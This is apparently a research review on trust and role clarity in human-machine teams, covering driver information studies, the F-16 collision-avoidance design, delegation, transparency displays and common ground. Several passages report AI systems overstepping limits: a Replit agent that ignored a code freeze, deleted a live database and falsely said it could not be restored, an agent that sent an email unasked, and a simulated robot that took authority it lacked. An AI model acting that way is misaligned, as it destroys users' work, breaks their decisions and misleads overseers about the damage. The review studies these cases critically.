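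Before the second drive, a researcher read out a script on what the car could and could not do, and why. The researcher explained, for instance, that a cheap camera has trouble in fog, rain or snow, or against a bright sky. A driver who hears only the rule "do not use in fog" has no reason to be careful in snow. Khastgir and colleagues use the term "informed safety" for the idea that drivers should learn a system's safety limits and enough about how it works to recognise situations that the instructions do not mention.

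| | Weak car, before | Weak car, after | Strong car, before | Strong car, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system, out of 100 | 32.4 | 65.4 | 54.2 | 70.5 |
| Unnecessary stops per person | 0.47 | 2.67 | 1.73 | 1.36 |
| Accidents per person | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

Of the 56 participants, 48 finished. The table covers the 21 with the weak car and the 12 with the strong one. The other 15 were a control group that received no information, and their trust did not change significantly from one drive to the next.

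The information appears to have made people trust both cars more, and the weak one almost as much as the strong one. This seems like poor calibration, since the weak car still failed at four hazards out of five, though the way the question defined trust partly explains it. The researchers told participants that trusting the system meant believing that "it does what it says on the box", and a car that fails exactly where the script warned it would meets that standard quite well.

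The first drive also ended in an accident for all 21 people in the weak car, who rated their trust straight afterwards. Only eight had an accident on the second drive. Some of the rise in trust may therefore reflect a better drive, and practice as well as information could have improved it. The extra unnecessary stops are also hard to interpret, because a drive that ends early leaves less time for them. They may reflect distrust, or sensible caution in a car that usually fails.

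Khastgir and colleagues also asked about "trust with the system", meaning a person's awareness of the limits and ability to work around them. This trust rose less, and the increase was not statistically significant. Several participants complained that the car gave no warnings. Knowing a camera's weaknesses seems to give a driver only limited help if the car does not also show what it is about to do.

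### Building the pilot's limits into the F-16

In the cases so far, the operator lacked information, but sometimes the system must be given the operator's limits. This was difficult for the designers of the F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system, because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose and did not want a computer to interrupt them.

The need for the system was clear. Collisions in which a working aircraft flies into the ground account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024). Even so, the system "met fierce resistance from the pilot community", according to *Distrust of Automation* (2017), a set of air safety slides from ASASI. Earlier devices had only warned pilots, which didn't help those who had blacked out, and had given so many needless warnings that some pilots switched them off.

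Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, list the three rules that guided the design, in order of priority:

1. Do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft.
2. Do not impede the pilot's mission.
3. Avoid collision with the ground.

The designers ranked preventing collisions last, below the pilot's limits, even though it is the system's whole purpose. If it came first, the system could make the aircraft pull up at the slightest doubt, and pilots would probably turn the system off. With this ranking, the designers accepted that the system might not prevent every crash. They aimed to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of collision that had happened before.

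To apply the second rule, engineers had to find out what pilots would regard as interference. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) describes the tests they used. Test pilots flew towards the ground in various conditions, pulled up when they reached their own limit of comfort, and rated their anxiety at that moment. The ratings helped to show whether the pilots had pulled up earlier or later than they intended.

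Earlier work had defined a nuisance by height above the ground, but the engineers found that time worked better. An automatic recovery was acceptable if it began no more than about 1.5 seconds before the last moment when a hard pull-up could still clear the ground. The manoeuvre also had to be as forceful as one a pilot would choose. The system rolls the aircraft level and pulls up at 5g, five times the force of gravity, as pilots learn to do in training.

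The software projects the aircraft's path over a digital map of the terrain. It calculates the latest moment a recovery could start, allowing for errors in the map and sensors, and acts only then. It has no information about whether the pilot is unconscious or deliberately flying low over a ridge. The 1.5-second limit substitutes for that information, because an alert pilot would normally have pulled up by then.

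### What pilots said about it

Lyons and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 experimental test pilots. The pilots said they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms, as the second rule requires. They also mentioned its reliability, the familiar pull-up, and two arrows on the display that move toward each other as a recovery approaches. The arrows let pilots see how close they are to the system's limit before it acts.

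This evidence supports the idea that people trust a system more when it respects their limits, and it comes from pilots who risk their lives in the aircraft. It is weaker as evidence of cause, because there was no comparison with a version that interfered more and the test pilots had seen the system succeed many times. Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter units, reports that 103 test flights produced 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure.

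The engineers also seem to have understood their users fairly well. Niedober and colleagues asked 15 of them how much automation they would be comfortable with, on a ten-point scale. 80% chose level 7, at which the computer does the whole job and then has to tell the human what it did. When the engineers guessed what pilots would choose, 46% picked level 7. In a related study, 65% of pilots chose that level.

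Ordinary squadron pilots have less contact with the engineers and may judge the system differently. In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed pilots in operational units over time about how their opinions of the system had developed, how well they understood it, what stories they had heard about it and whether it had changed their behaviour. Stories may matter a good deal because most pilots will never need the system to save them. By 2016 the system was on more than 600 F-16s, and Air Combat Command had credited it with saving four pilots.

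### Playbook delegation

The F-16's designers could measure the pilots' limit once and build it in, because it is much the same on every flight. A search operator's limits change from building to building, so she needs a quick way to state them. The human-factors researchers Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman modelled their playbook delegation method on team sports, in which a coach calls a play that the team has practised and the players work out the details on the field.

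A play is a type of task that the operator and the system both know, with some details left open. The operator can give only a goal, or can also set limits and fix particular steps, and the system plans the rest. For example, she might call for the play "search a floor" and tell the robot to search the second floor, look for survivors before mapping, stay out of rooms 4 and 7, and return within 25 minutes. The robot then chooses its route, its speed and the order in which it searches the other rooms.

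She and the robot both already know what the task generally involves, so she needs to mention only what is special about this one. The robot can also detect conflicts between her limits before it starts. If the quickest permitted route takes 31 minutes, for example, it can ask whether she would rather allow more time or skip some rooms, instead of breaking one of her limits without telling her.

Zacharias and colleagues describe a project of this kind as one of their examples. The operator picks a play and a type of unmanned vehicle by mouse or touch. The system generates plans, then shows a proposed vehicle and route on a map so the operator can inspect the plan before the vehicle leaves. Another display compares the quality of plays.

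A playbook cannot enforce a limit that the operator forgets to mention, perhaps because it seems obvious to her that the robot should not drag rubble away from a cracked wall. Seeing the plan may remind her, and *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) proposes a way to act on her objection. The user asks why the plan contains one step rather than another, and the planner adds the question as a constraint. If she asks why the robot is not taking the north stairs, the planner makes a new plan that requires them, and she can compare the results.

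This is model reconciliation in reverse, because the person's question changes the planner's problem. If the new plan takes two minutes longer, she may decide the detour is worth it. If it breaks the battery rule, she has learned about that limit.

### An AI agent that ignored a stated limit

These methods assume that a planner will obey a constraint once it is in the model. An AI agent usually receives its limits as written instructions, and the language model behind it may fail to follow them.

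In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit. He declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. The agent nevertheless deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. It also wrongly reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it. He described the episode on X as it unfolded.

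The agent's instructions already included the freeze, so there was no missing information for an explanation to supply. Lemkin publicly asked how anyone could use the tool for live software if it ignored orders. He now expected the agent to be less proficient on future tasks, which was reasonable. Its skill at writing code had not changed, but he could no longer count on it to stop when told to, or to report the damage accurately.

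The incident shows why an operator should ask whether anything besides the instruction enforces a limit, although a single case cannot show how often agents break stated limits. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. It would also add a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change the code. Operators would then need less trust in the agent, because a freeze would no longer depend entirely on its compliance.

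## When it is unclear who does what and who decides

An operator and a robot can work towards the same goal within the same limits and still leave a job undone, if she thinks the robot is doing it and the robot's software assigns it to her. This is harder for her to notice than a robot with the wrong goal, because she can see the robot doing the wrong thing, such as sweeping empty corridors, but there are few signs that nobody is doing a job.

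Besides a task and the authority that goes with it, a role usually includes a duty to back up a partner. *Put Words into Action* (Kroon, 2025) draws on research on human teams to describe backing up a teammate as coaching them, assisting them, or taking over some of their work.

Suppose the search robot sends thermal images out of the building, and either the operator or the robot's software has to examine them for body heat. Each may have a different idea of whose task this is:

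| | Software leaves the images to the operator | Software examines the images |
|---|---|---|
| Operator thinks it is her task | She examines them | Both examine them |
| Operator thinks it is the robot's task | Nobody examines them | The robot examines them |

If nobody examines the images and rescuers later find a survivor in a room the robot already passed, the operator will probably blame the robot's heat detection, even though it was never switched on.

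She can also misunderstand the robot's authority. She may think that the software only suggests which rooms are empty and that she decides whether rescuers can skip them. If it marks rooms as clear on the rescuers' maps without her approval, it has made a decision she thought was hers, even if every mark is correct. She may also not know when she has to back up the software. If it stops examining images in thick smoke and she is unaware that she has to check them herself, she will take the lack of alerts to mean that the rooms are empty.

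### Fixed and changing divisions of work

Engineers call the division of work between people and machines allocation of function. Baber, Waterson and colleagues (2024) trace it to a 1951 list, by Fitts and others, of which tasks people do better and which machines do better. A designer can use such a list to assign every task permanently. The operator then has only one arrangement to learn, but it may stop making sense when conditions change. For example, software that reads thermal images better than the operator in clear air may read them worse in smoke.

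The alternative is to move tasks between person and machine during the work. In adaptive automation, for example, a machine takes over a task when it detects a change in the person, such as physical signs of a high workload. This could help an overloaded operator, but she is also the least likely to notice that the machine has taken over a task, or that it has handed the task back once she is calmer. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, point out that people set the triggers in advance. An operator could therefore learn them before the mission.

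When a system switches between the subordinate, peer and supervisor roles that Zacharias and colleagues describe, authority changes along with the work. As a subordinate, the search robot would propose that a room is clear and wait for the operator to decide. As a peer, it might clear rooms on one floor by itself while she handled another. As a supervisor, it might order everyone out when it detects gas. She would have more to keep track of than an F-16 pilot, whose collision avoidance system takes control in only one situation.

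When partners have different roles, the same event can mean different things. Baber and colleagues simulated four software agents exploring a maze. A red square in the maze is a token for the agent that collects tokens, but it traps the leader until a teammate changes the square's colour. An observer who sees an agent stop on a red square needs to know its role to tell whether it is working or stuck.

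Baber and colleagues also propose that trust should influence who gets which job. Each agent would score its teammates on capability, predictability and integrity, and update the scores during the mission. If the most capable agent had a low trust score, the team might give the job to the next most capable one. This could make sense for a human operator too, since she gains little from an excellent image detector if she rechecks every image. But the trust scores come from a simulation without human participants, so they are not evidence of how people's trust responds when roles change.

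One experiment compared two ways of organising the same work. In a simulated mission to defend a base, 24 participants each managed several unmanned vehicles with a teammate, who was human for some participants and a machine for others. In the operator-driven arrangement, the participant supervised the teammate. In the role-driven arrangement, the two divided the mission's tasks by role. Every participant tried both arrangements at two levels of difficulty, in four 30-minute missions.

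When teams divided the work by role, they did better on all measures of performance and participants had a lower workload. These benefits are not in themselves evidence that clearer roles raise trust. Teams with a machine performed as well as all-human teams, but participants rated human teammates higher on trust and reliability.

### Agreeing on roles before the work starts

Walliser (2017), in *Social Interactions with Autonomous Agents*, tested whether people work better with a machine after an exercise borrowed from human team building. Shaw (2022), in *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, describes the design and results of two such experiments, each with 60 participants. The participants played a US Navy training game in which they defended a group of ships against missiles. Half of them had a partner at a second computer who worked for the experimenters. The other half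 believed that their partner was an autonomous system, and the second computer was on with nobody sitting at it.

In the first experiment, the researchers told some participants that their partner was a teammate and others that it was a tool they could direct or bypass. Participants who were told they had a teammate reported more trust and a stronger sense of shared goals, whether the partner was presented as a human or a machine. The label apparently raised their trust, but they did not report clearer roles or score higher in the game, and nothing suggests that the partner deserved the extra trust.

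In the second experiment, half the participants completed a formal exercise in setting goals and clarifying roles. The other half played a cooperative version of Tetris with their partner, so both groups had some experience of working together. Participants who did the exercise reported clearer roles, a stronger sense of shared goals and more trust, and they scored higher in the game. The benefit to trust did not differ significantly between human and machine partners.

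This is one of the closest tests of the Air Force claim, because the researchers varied whether participants discussed goals and roles beforehand and measured trust as well as performance. However, participants discussed goals and roles in the same exercise, so their effects cannot be separated. Participants may also have trusted the partner more because they were doing better in the mission. The comparison group spent its preparation time on an unrelated game, so part of the gain may have come from thinking about the mission in advance.

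Another way to learn a partner's role is to perform it. In *Human-robot cross-training* (2013), Nikolaidis and Shah trained people and robots by having them swap roles. During the swap, the person shows the robot how they would like its part done and sees the work from the robot's position. Experiments with 36 participants compared this with a standard method in which the robot learns from rewards.

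Teams that had swapped roles performed significantly better, and their human members trusted the robot more. MIT News reports that the robots' learning algorithms also predicted the person's next action with much less uncertainty. In a questionnaire, people who had swapped roles were far more likely to say that the robot had worked according to their preferences. Nikolaidis and Shah (2012) had already found this difference in *Human-Robot Interactive Planning Using Cross-Training*.

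The researchers measured trust, among other things, but swapping roles changed both the robot and the person's understanding of it. A robot that has learned how someone likes the work done is a better partner for that person and deserves more trust. To isolate the effect of understanding, an experimenter could let people practise the robot's role while preventing the robot from learning from them.

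### Keeping roles in view

An operator may know her role at the start and abandon it when something unexpected happens. In *A Framework for Engineering Human/Agent Teaming Systems*, Evertsz and Thangarajah (2020) tested whether diagrams of the team's goal and roles would prevent this. Their 16 participants played a version of the strategy game StarCraft. Each controlled one of four marines who had to surround and protect a messenger on the way to a base, while software controlled the other three. A marine could usually beat one attacker but not two, so the marines had to help one another without leaving gaps around the messenger.

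Eight participants learned to read diagrams of how the team's goal broke down into smaller goals, who was responsible for each and how the team was organised. Whenever they had to coordinate with the others during the game, another diagram showed the team's current plan with the actual positions filled in, such as which marine would meet an attack and who would cover the gap. The other eight participants had only a written description telling them to defend the west side and keep the team in view.

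Evertsz and Thangarajah recorded whether each participant did the right thing at seven points. If the messenger died, the game restarted from the next point, so everyone attempted all seven.

| What the participant had to do | With diagrams (out of 8) | Without diagrams (out of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep formation | 8 | 7 |
| Stay out of the fight in the east | 7 | 2 |
| Move north-west to fill a gap | 7 | 0 |
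| Fight the attacker from the north | 7 | 0 |
| Return to formation | 6 | 6 |
| Fight in the west while moving east with the team | 6 | 0 |
| Fight the attacker from the south-east | 6 | 0 |

Six of the eight people without diagrams ran east to join a fight, though the instructions had made them responsible for the west. They remembered the instructions, but the discussion afterwards made clear that they had seen the attack as a surprise that made the original plan useless. The diagram may have helped the others stay put because it showed that the plan already took the attack into account.

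The size of the difference is partly due to the study design. The diagrams included an instruction to fill the gap in the north-west, a part of the plan that people without diagrams had no way to know about. So the result there shows the value of having the information more than the value of a diagram. The eastern fight is a fairer comparison, since both groups knew which side was theirs.

The researchers measured performance and say they did not address trust. Still, the people who ran east acted as if their teammates could not handle the attack without them. An operator who knows her own role but cannot see that the robot's plan covers an emergency may take over its work for the same reason.

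### Who hands out the work

Someone also has to decide who gets which task. In 2015, Gombolay and colleagues varied how much of the scheduling a person controlled when working with a human assistant and a robotic one. The robot was better than people at allocating the work, and participants preferred to leave the decision to it. In a summary of research on such three-member teams, Kroon reports that giving a robot more authority increased trust and willingness to work with it more than giving a human the same authority did. People still rated the human as the better teammate.

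This suggests that an operator can trust a robot without keeping every decision for herself. She may be glad to hand over scheduling if the robot does it faster. But deciding who fetches a part is easier to give up than deciding who enters an unstable room, and in these teams the robot had its authority from the start.

Kroon studied a robot that took authority it did not have. Thirty people led a simulated flood rescue with two robots. RescueBot explored by itself, while HelperBot followed the person's orders, and RescueBot had to ask the person before using HelperBot. After about four minutes, RescueBot called HelperBot to its side without asking. Kroon had it do so for a reason that still served the mission, such as rescuing a victim, so the breach concerned only who had the right to decide.

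Participants' average trust score was about 65 two minutes into the mission, 61 just after the breach and 57 at the end. RescueBot promised to do better, and for half the participants it also became more deferential and offered a button to stop it from calling HelperBot. Nine of the 15 people with the button used it, but these changes did not restore trust any better than the promise alone.

The fall over the whole mission was statistically significant, but the breach may explain only part of it. Every participant experienced the breach, so there is no comparison with an obedient robot. The simulation also slowed badly as the mission went on, and people complained that the robots were slow and hard to keep track of.

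Participants' comments suggest that they judged the breach partly by what they lost because of it. One would have liked to keep HelperBot, which had left "right as i needed him", but did not think they needed full control if the robots kept reporting what they were doing. Another believed that the robots had "only followed what they were told". This person did not notice that they had lost a decision, so the loss could hardly have reduced their trust.

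### When the person is the backup

An operator who takes over a machine's task may distrust it, or may think that backing it up is part of her job. An experiment Shaw describes shows how hard it is to tell which. Participants defended one zone against simulated enemies while an autonomous teammate defended another, and they could enter the teammate's zone to help. They gained 50 points when the teammate destroyed a major enemy in its own zone, but only 30 when they destroyed one there themselves.

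People intervened more when the risk was high, even though this did not significantly raise their scores. Shaw treats the interventions as a sign of low trust and concludes that people may give themselves unnecessary work when the stakes are high. But more enemies got through the machine's zone than the participant's, so participants had some reason to help. Under the scoring, they had to decide for themselves when to step in, and someone who felt responsible for the whole defence might step in more often under high risk without trusting the machine any less. The number of interventions can be used to measure trust only if participants agree about when they are supposed to help.

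In other cases, a person is assigned to back up the machine but fails to do so. On 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take control if the software failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the employee had been looking at her phone.

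The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the collision but never identified her as a pedestrian. The design relied on the employee to brake hard once a crash was imminent. Investigators concluded that the employee would probably have had time to avoid the collision or lessen the impact if she had been paying attention. They named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor supervision of its test drivers and its lack of adequate measures against complacency as contributing factors. Uber had earlier cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

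Formally, the employee had a task, the authority to brake and a duty to back up the software. The engineers designed the car's emergency response around that role, but the company did too little to check that anyone was performing it. The investigation did not measure the employee's trust, but her complacency suggests that she relied on the car too much, which is the opposite of the loss of trust described in the Air Force claim.

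A calculation with invented numbers shows how much safety can depend on the supervisor watching the road. Suppose a car mishandles 10 out of every 1,000 hazards, and an attentive supervisor corrects nine of those, leaving one dangerous failure. If she watches the road only half the time, and corrects the same share of the failures she sees, she corrects an average of 4.5, and 5.5 remain. The risk is five and a half times as high, even though the car performs the same. Someone who estimated the pair's proficiency from the car's record and the supervisor's job description would greatly overestimate it.

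### An autopilot and a wingman

Lyons and colleagues argue that a pilot depends on an autopilot and a wingman in different ways. The autopilot makes difficult decisions about stability, but the pilot treats it almost as part of the controls. It has a narrow job, and the pilot can easily check whether it is holding the right height and heading. The job of a wingman, the pilot of an accompanying aircraft, is much less defined and includes protecting the lead pilot from whatever comes up. Lyons and colleagues expect that a pilot who happily uses an autopilot would recoil from a dangerous mission with a drone as wingman.

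The pilot has to give up control to the drone, trusting that it will help when needed. A good record of level flight is little evidence that it will. It may be impossible to list in advance everything the drone should do as wingman, since part of that role is noticing when the lead pilot needs backup.

Interviews with 166 US Air Force pilots, 131 of whom flew the F-16 and 35 the F-22, fit this account fairly well. The pilots read descriptions of two future systems and named the biggest barriers to trusting each. One system would automatically avoid collisions between aircraft. The other, an autonomous wingman, would fly itself but follow general commands from the lead pilot.

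Pilots mainly worried about the collision system's performance. They asked whether it would work reliably and whether it would interfere when they deliberately flew close to another aircraft. Both F-16 and F-22 pilots worried about the wingman's extra workload and the absence of a human decision maker. F-16 pilots also mentioned reliability, and F-22 pilots doubted that the wingman could adapt to new situations. Some pilots also asked who would be accountable for its actions.

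Workload matters to trust because it follows from the division of roles. A human wingman needs little direction, but the pilots expected that leading a machine would add work in an already busy cockpit. Even an aircraft that flies perfectly could make the pair less proficient if the lead pilot had to keep telling it what to do. The concern about a missing human is mostly about authority, since pilots feared that the machine would make the wrong decision in a difficult situation.

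These are forecasts by pilots who had never flown with such a wingman and who were asked specifically about barriers. They also saw advantages, such as sending the drone against especially dangerous targets or using it to carry extra weapons and sensors. Experience may change their expectations. The War Zone's *Navy Fighter Pilots Need To Gain Trust In Pilotless Wingmen* reports the view that pilots will need to fly with these aircraft and then review why the aircraft behaved as they did, as they would with a human colleague.

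### An AI agent that acts without asking

Software that only makes recommendations leaves the decision to the user, but an AI agent can also carry them out. In *Assistant or Actor?* (July 2026), Pochampally, An and Chen studied when people want an agent to do this. Twenty computer science undergraduates used OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent that can search files, run commands and send messages. All had used ChatGPT, but they had little experience with agents. They worked with invented documents and a test email account.

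The students gave the agent five tasks and rated each one from 1 to 5 on measures including how well the agent had done, how much they trusted it and how strongly they wanted it to ask before acting.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
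| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Choose and check a file for submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Students trusted the agent least with the email, and wanted it to ask first much more than in any other task. All 20 mentioned that it had sent the message without a preview or confirmation. Choosing the wrong file for a graded assignment might have been a more serious mistake, but the students could check the agent's choice before submitting it, while they had no control over the email once it was sent.

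Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", in which the user understands what the agent did and accepts that it acted competently, but wishes it had not acted without permission. An explanation can clear up an automation surprise, but it cannot give the user back the decision after the email has been sent.

The study measured trust directly, but its explanation for the pattern is less certain than the pattern itself. The email also had the lowest success rating, so some students may have trusted the agent less because it wrote a weaker email. The task differed from the submission check in other ways, including the social awkwardness of sending a professor a bad message. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of an action being irreversible from the effect of other people seeing it.

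It is also unclear how far the agent exceeded its instructions, since the task was to write and send an email. One student admitted telling it to send the message once it was written, but still thought it should have stopped for a review. The student seems to have used "send" to describe the finished job, while the agent treated it as permission to take the last step. A shared understanding of the task can therefore leave open who makes the final decision.

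Small, harmless actions caused a milder form of the same problem. Eight students were surprised that the agent had saved the schedule as a file without mentioning it. One said it was "scary" to see the agent send emails and change files without permission. But students did not lose trust in everything the agent did. Their ratings for the other four tasks were close together, which suggests they doubted its right to take certain actions more than its general ability.

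Fifteen of the 20 students asked for better previews, and 13 wanted stronger requests for confirmation. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that users could set permissions for each type of action, for example by telling an agent always to ask before it sends an email and never to ask before it searches a folder. This would settle who decides before the work begins. But setting permissions takes some effort, and the researchers warn that people faced with too many options may allow everything or nothing. A short list of permissions, limited to actions that are hard to undo or visible to others, would cover the email but probably not the unexpected schedule file. A running record of changed files would be enough for the schedule, because the students needed to know the file was there more than they needed to approve it.

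## How people and systems reach a common understanding of the work

An operator can set permissions in advance for decisions such as whether an agent may send an email, but no operator can list every such decision. The operator and the system have to work out the rest during the task. People often do this with each other. A colleague who gets a vague instruction asks what it means, hesitates or looks puzzled. Researchers have studied how these exchanges work and tried to build equivalents into machines.

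### Common ground

*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) gives the example of two pianists playing a duet, who have to coordinate both content, by playing the same piece, and process, by starting together and matching each other's tempo and volume. They cannot begin without a great deal of common ground. Clark's chapter *Common ground* adds that people base joint actions only on information they think they share.

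Grounding is the process of adding to shared understanding. One person says something, and the other gives evidence of having understood it, such as a nod, a relevant answer or the action the first person wanted. They move on once they have enough evidence for their purpose. A nod is enough for "turn left", but a rescuer who reads out the number of an unstable room will probably want to hear it repeated.

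Clark divided common ground into three parts: what partners share at the start, the record they build of what has happened between them, and what they perceive of the current situation. Wray, Kirk and Folsom-Kovarik (2022) apply this division to military operators and software agents in *Improving Common Ground in Human-Machine Teaming*. The search operator and her robot might start with the same floor plan, add her instruction to skip room 4, and both detect smoke in the stairwell. They can fail to share any one of these and still share the others.

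Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, extended Clark's account from conversation to teamwork. In their view, partners can coordinate only if they can predict each other's attitudes and actions, and common ground makes that possible. Joint work also assumes a Basic Compact, their term for an agreement to make coordination easier and prevent it from breaking down. Each partner commits to aligning its goals with the others' to some degree and to doing its share of maintaining and repairing common ground.

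The agreement is usually unspoken. Klein, Woods and colleagues note in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* that partners depend on subtle signals to show whether they are still taking part. Machines give few such signals unless someone designs them in. A machine partner also has to be directable, meaning that the others can change what it is doing when priorities change.

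A robot cannot agree to the compact in the ordinary sense, so its designers have to make it act as the compact requires. For example, if the search robot finds its route to a room blocked, it may be sensible for it to move on to the next one, but unless it reports the change, its operator will still think it is about to search the first room.

### One breakdown and its repair

The robot is outside room 8 and still has to search rooms 1, 9 and 10. The entrance is beside room 1. The operator tells the robot to leave "the far room" until last. She means room 10, which is furthest from the entrance. Its floor looks weak, and she wants an engineer to check it before the robot goes in. The robot's software measures distance from the robot, so it puts room 1 last.

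1. **She notices.** After room 9, she expects the robot to turn back towards room 1, but the display shows room 10 as its next destination.
2. **She stops it.** She presses pause before it reaches the door.
3. **She finds the difference.** The display lists room 10 and then room 1, which it labels "last, as instructed". She can see that the software recorded her instruction but applied it to the wrong room.
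4. **She corrects it and gives the reason.** She tells the robot to search room 10 last because the floor is weak.
5. **The robot confirms.** It displays the new order and marks the weak floor on the map.
6. **Both keep the correction.** She uses room numbers from then on, and the software treats the floor as a hazard in later plans.

The repair depended on her expecting the robot to go somewhere other than room 10. An operator with no idea where it would go next would have seen nothing odd about that destination. The display also had to show the destination early enough for her to act.

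The reason she gave in the fourth step is more useful than the correction alone, because the software can drop the restriction without another instruction if the engineer reports that the floor is sound. The label in the third step limits the damage to her trust. She now doubts how the robot interprets vague phrases, but she doesn't need to wonder whether it ignores orders. Better software might have avoided the problem by noticing that "the far room" could mean either of two rooms and asking which she meant.

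Finding the difference can be the hardest part. Wray and colleagues describe an air-defence agent that wants to send a friendly aircraft to identify a possibly hostile one, while the operator wants to send it on patrol. The same disagreement could have several causes, and each needs a different repair:

| Possible cause | Repair |
|---|---|
| New tactics say to ignore aircraft that are not heading for friendly forces, but the agent still follows the old ones | Update the agent's procedures |
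| The operator knows that friendly forces have already targeted the aircraft | Tell the agent |
| The operator has not noticed the aircraft | The agent alerts the operator |

An operator who overrode the agent would get the patrol in all three cases, but in the last one would never find out about the aircraft. Wray and colleagues suggest that an agent should keep separate models of what it believes, what the operator probably believes and what they have in common, so it can look for the source of a disagreement. The two problems they consider most urgent are that tactics and norms change after training, and that people and machines perceive a scene differently. This ranking reflects their experience of building military systems, and they had not yet tested the use of separate models.

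### Shared mental models

A shared mental model is a set of expectations that lasts longer than common ground, which changes from minute to minute. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, divides shared mental models into a task model, which covers goals and procedures, and a team model, which covers roles and what members expect of each other. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) explains that shared expectations let a team coordinate with less talk, for example when a flight crew anticipates a handover. It adds that team members need to know who knows what, so that each question goes to the right person. An operator similarly needs to know what a robot can be relied on for in each setting, because its thermal camera may be reliable in one room and useless in the next.

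A common way to measure similarity is to have team members rate how closely pairs of concepts are related, and then correlate the ratings. In this invented example, an operator and two rescuers rate four pairs from 1 (unrelated) to 7 (closely related).

| How closely related are these, for this robot? | Operator | Rescuer A | Rescuer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery level and route | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Smoke and reliability of the camera | 5 | 6 | 6 |
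| Mapping and order of rooms | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Radio signal and speed | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The operator's ratings correlate at 0.89 with rescuer A's and at −0.45 with rescuer B's. Rescuer B apparently believes that the robot visits rooms in whatever order suits its map. If the robot does this, rescuer B has the most accurate model and the other two share a mistake. Researchers therefore need to measure accuracy as well as similarity, usually by comparing each person's ratings with an expert's.

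The method is also hard to apply to machines. A planner can't rate how closely battery and route are related. A language model will give a rating when asked, but the rating may have little to do with how the model behaves. Tests based on predictions, like those of Sanneman and Shah, avoid this problem by checking the person's beliefs against the robot's choices.

In 2022, Beau Schelble and colleagues compared teams of three people with teams in which AI agents replaced one or two of them. The teams managed simulated emergencies, and the researchers measured trust and how similar the teammates' mental models were. People felt that they shared less understanding with agents than with human teammates, and the similarity of mental models varied more in the mixed teams. People trusted agents less when both their teammates were agents than when one was human. Communicating about actions and stating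 goals explicitly helped the mixed teams develop a shared understanding.

These results suggest that trust and shared understanding may go together, but they do not show that one causes the other. Schelble and colleagues varied the number of agents on the team, which could have affected trust and similarity separately. Good performance could also raise both, and people who already trust a partner may assume that it sees the task as they do. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* presents shared mental models as a source of trust, but in a conceptual diagram, not as an experimental result.

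The naval game, in which an exercise on goals and roles raised both trust and scores, still comes closest to a causal test. A clearer causal test would have to make some people's models more like the machine's, keep the machine's performance the same and then measure trust.

Research on human partners gives some reason to expect that a common understanding of the work affects trust. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* describes experiments in which people kept relying on a capable partner who made occasional mistakes, but quickly withdrew when they inferred deception or misaligned intentions. A person with an inaccurate model of a partner is more likely to wrongly infer either.

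### Showing goals, reasons and expected outcomes

Transparency displays give the operator part of the system's picture without waiting for her to ask. The best-known scheme comes from Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory, who divide the information into three levels. For the search robot, the levels might look like this:

| Level | What the operator learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
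| 1 | The system's goal, current state and plan | "Searching for survivors. Next: room 9." |
| 2 | Its reasons, including the limits it is following | "Room 9 first because of a sound. Reserve: 15% of battery." |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how sure it is | "Back at entrance in 11 minutes with 22% left, give or take 5%." |

Each level addresses a different misunderstanding. The first would reveal if a robot was making a map. The operator would have learned about the battery reserve from the second. The third would let her anticipate a problem, since the lower end of the battery forecast is only two points above the reserve.

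In a 2016 experiment by Joseph Mercado and colleagues, participants directed several unmanned vehicles with help from an agent that recommended two plans for each mission. Participants saw three levels of detail, in an order that varied between people: basic information about the plans, that information plus the agent's reasoning, and both of these plus information about uncertainty. In three of every eight missions, the agent's first choice was wrong because it lacked outside information, such as what the commander intended.

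As the agent became more transparent, participants performed better, trusted it more and found it easier to use, with no increase in workload or response times. They could not have achieved the better performance by accepting every recommendation. They apparently used the agent's reasons to work out when it was missing something they knew.

The rise in trust is harder to interpret because the agent was wrong equally often at every level. Participants who could now spot its errors had good reason to be more willing to work with it, but no reason to think its recommendations were more accurate. A single trust rating could reflect either that willingness or a belief that the agent was more accurate.

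A 2022 review by Koen van de Merwe and colleagues also found that transparency had promising effects on people's awareness of the situation and their performance, without adding to their mental workload. But *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* cites studies in which explanations did not reliably help people judge when a system would succeed, and sometimes led them to rely on it too much or too little.

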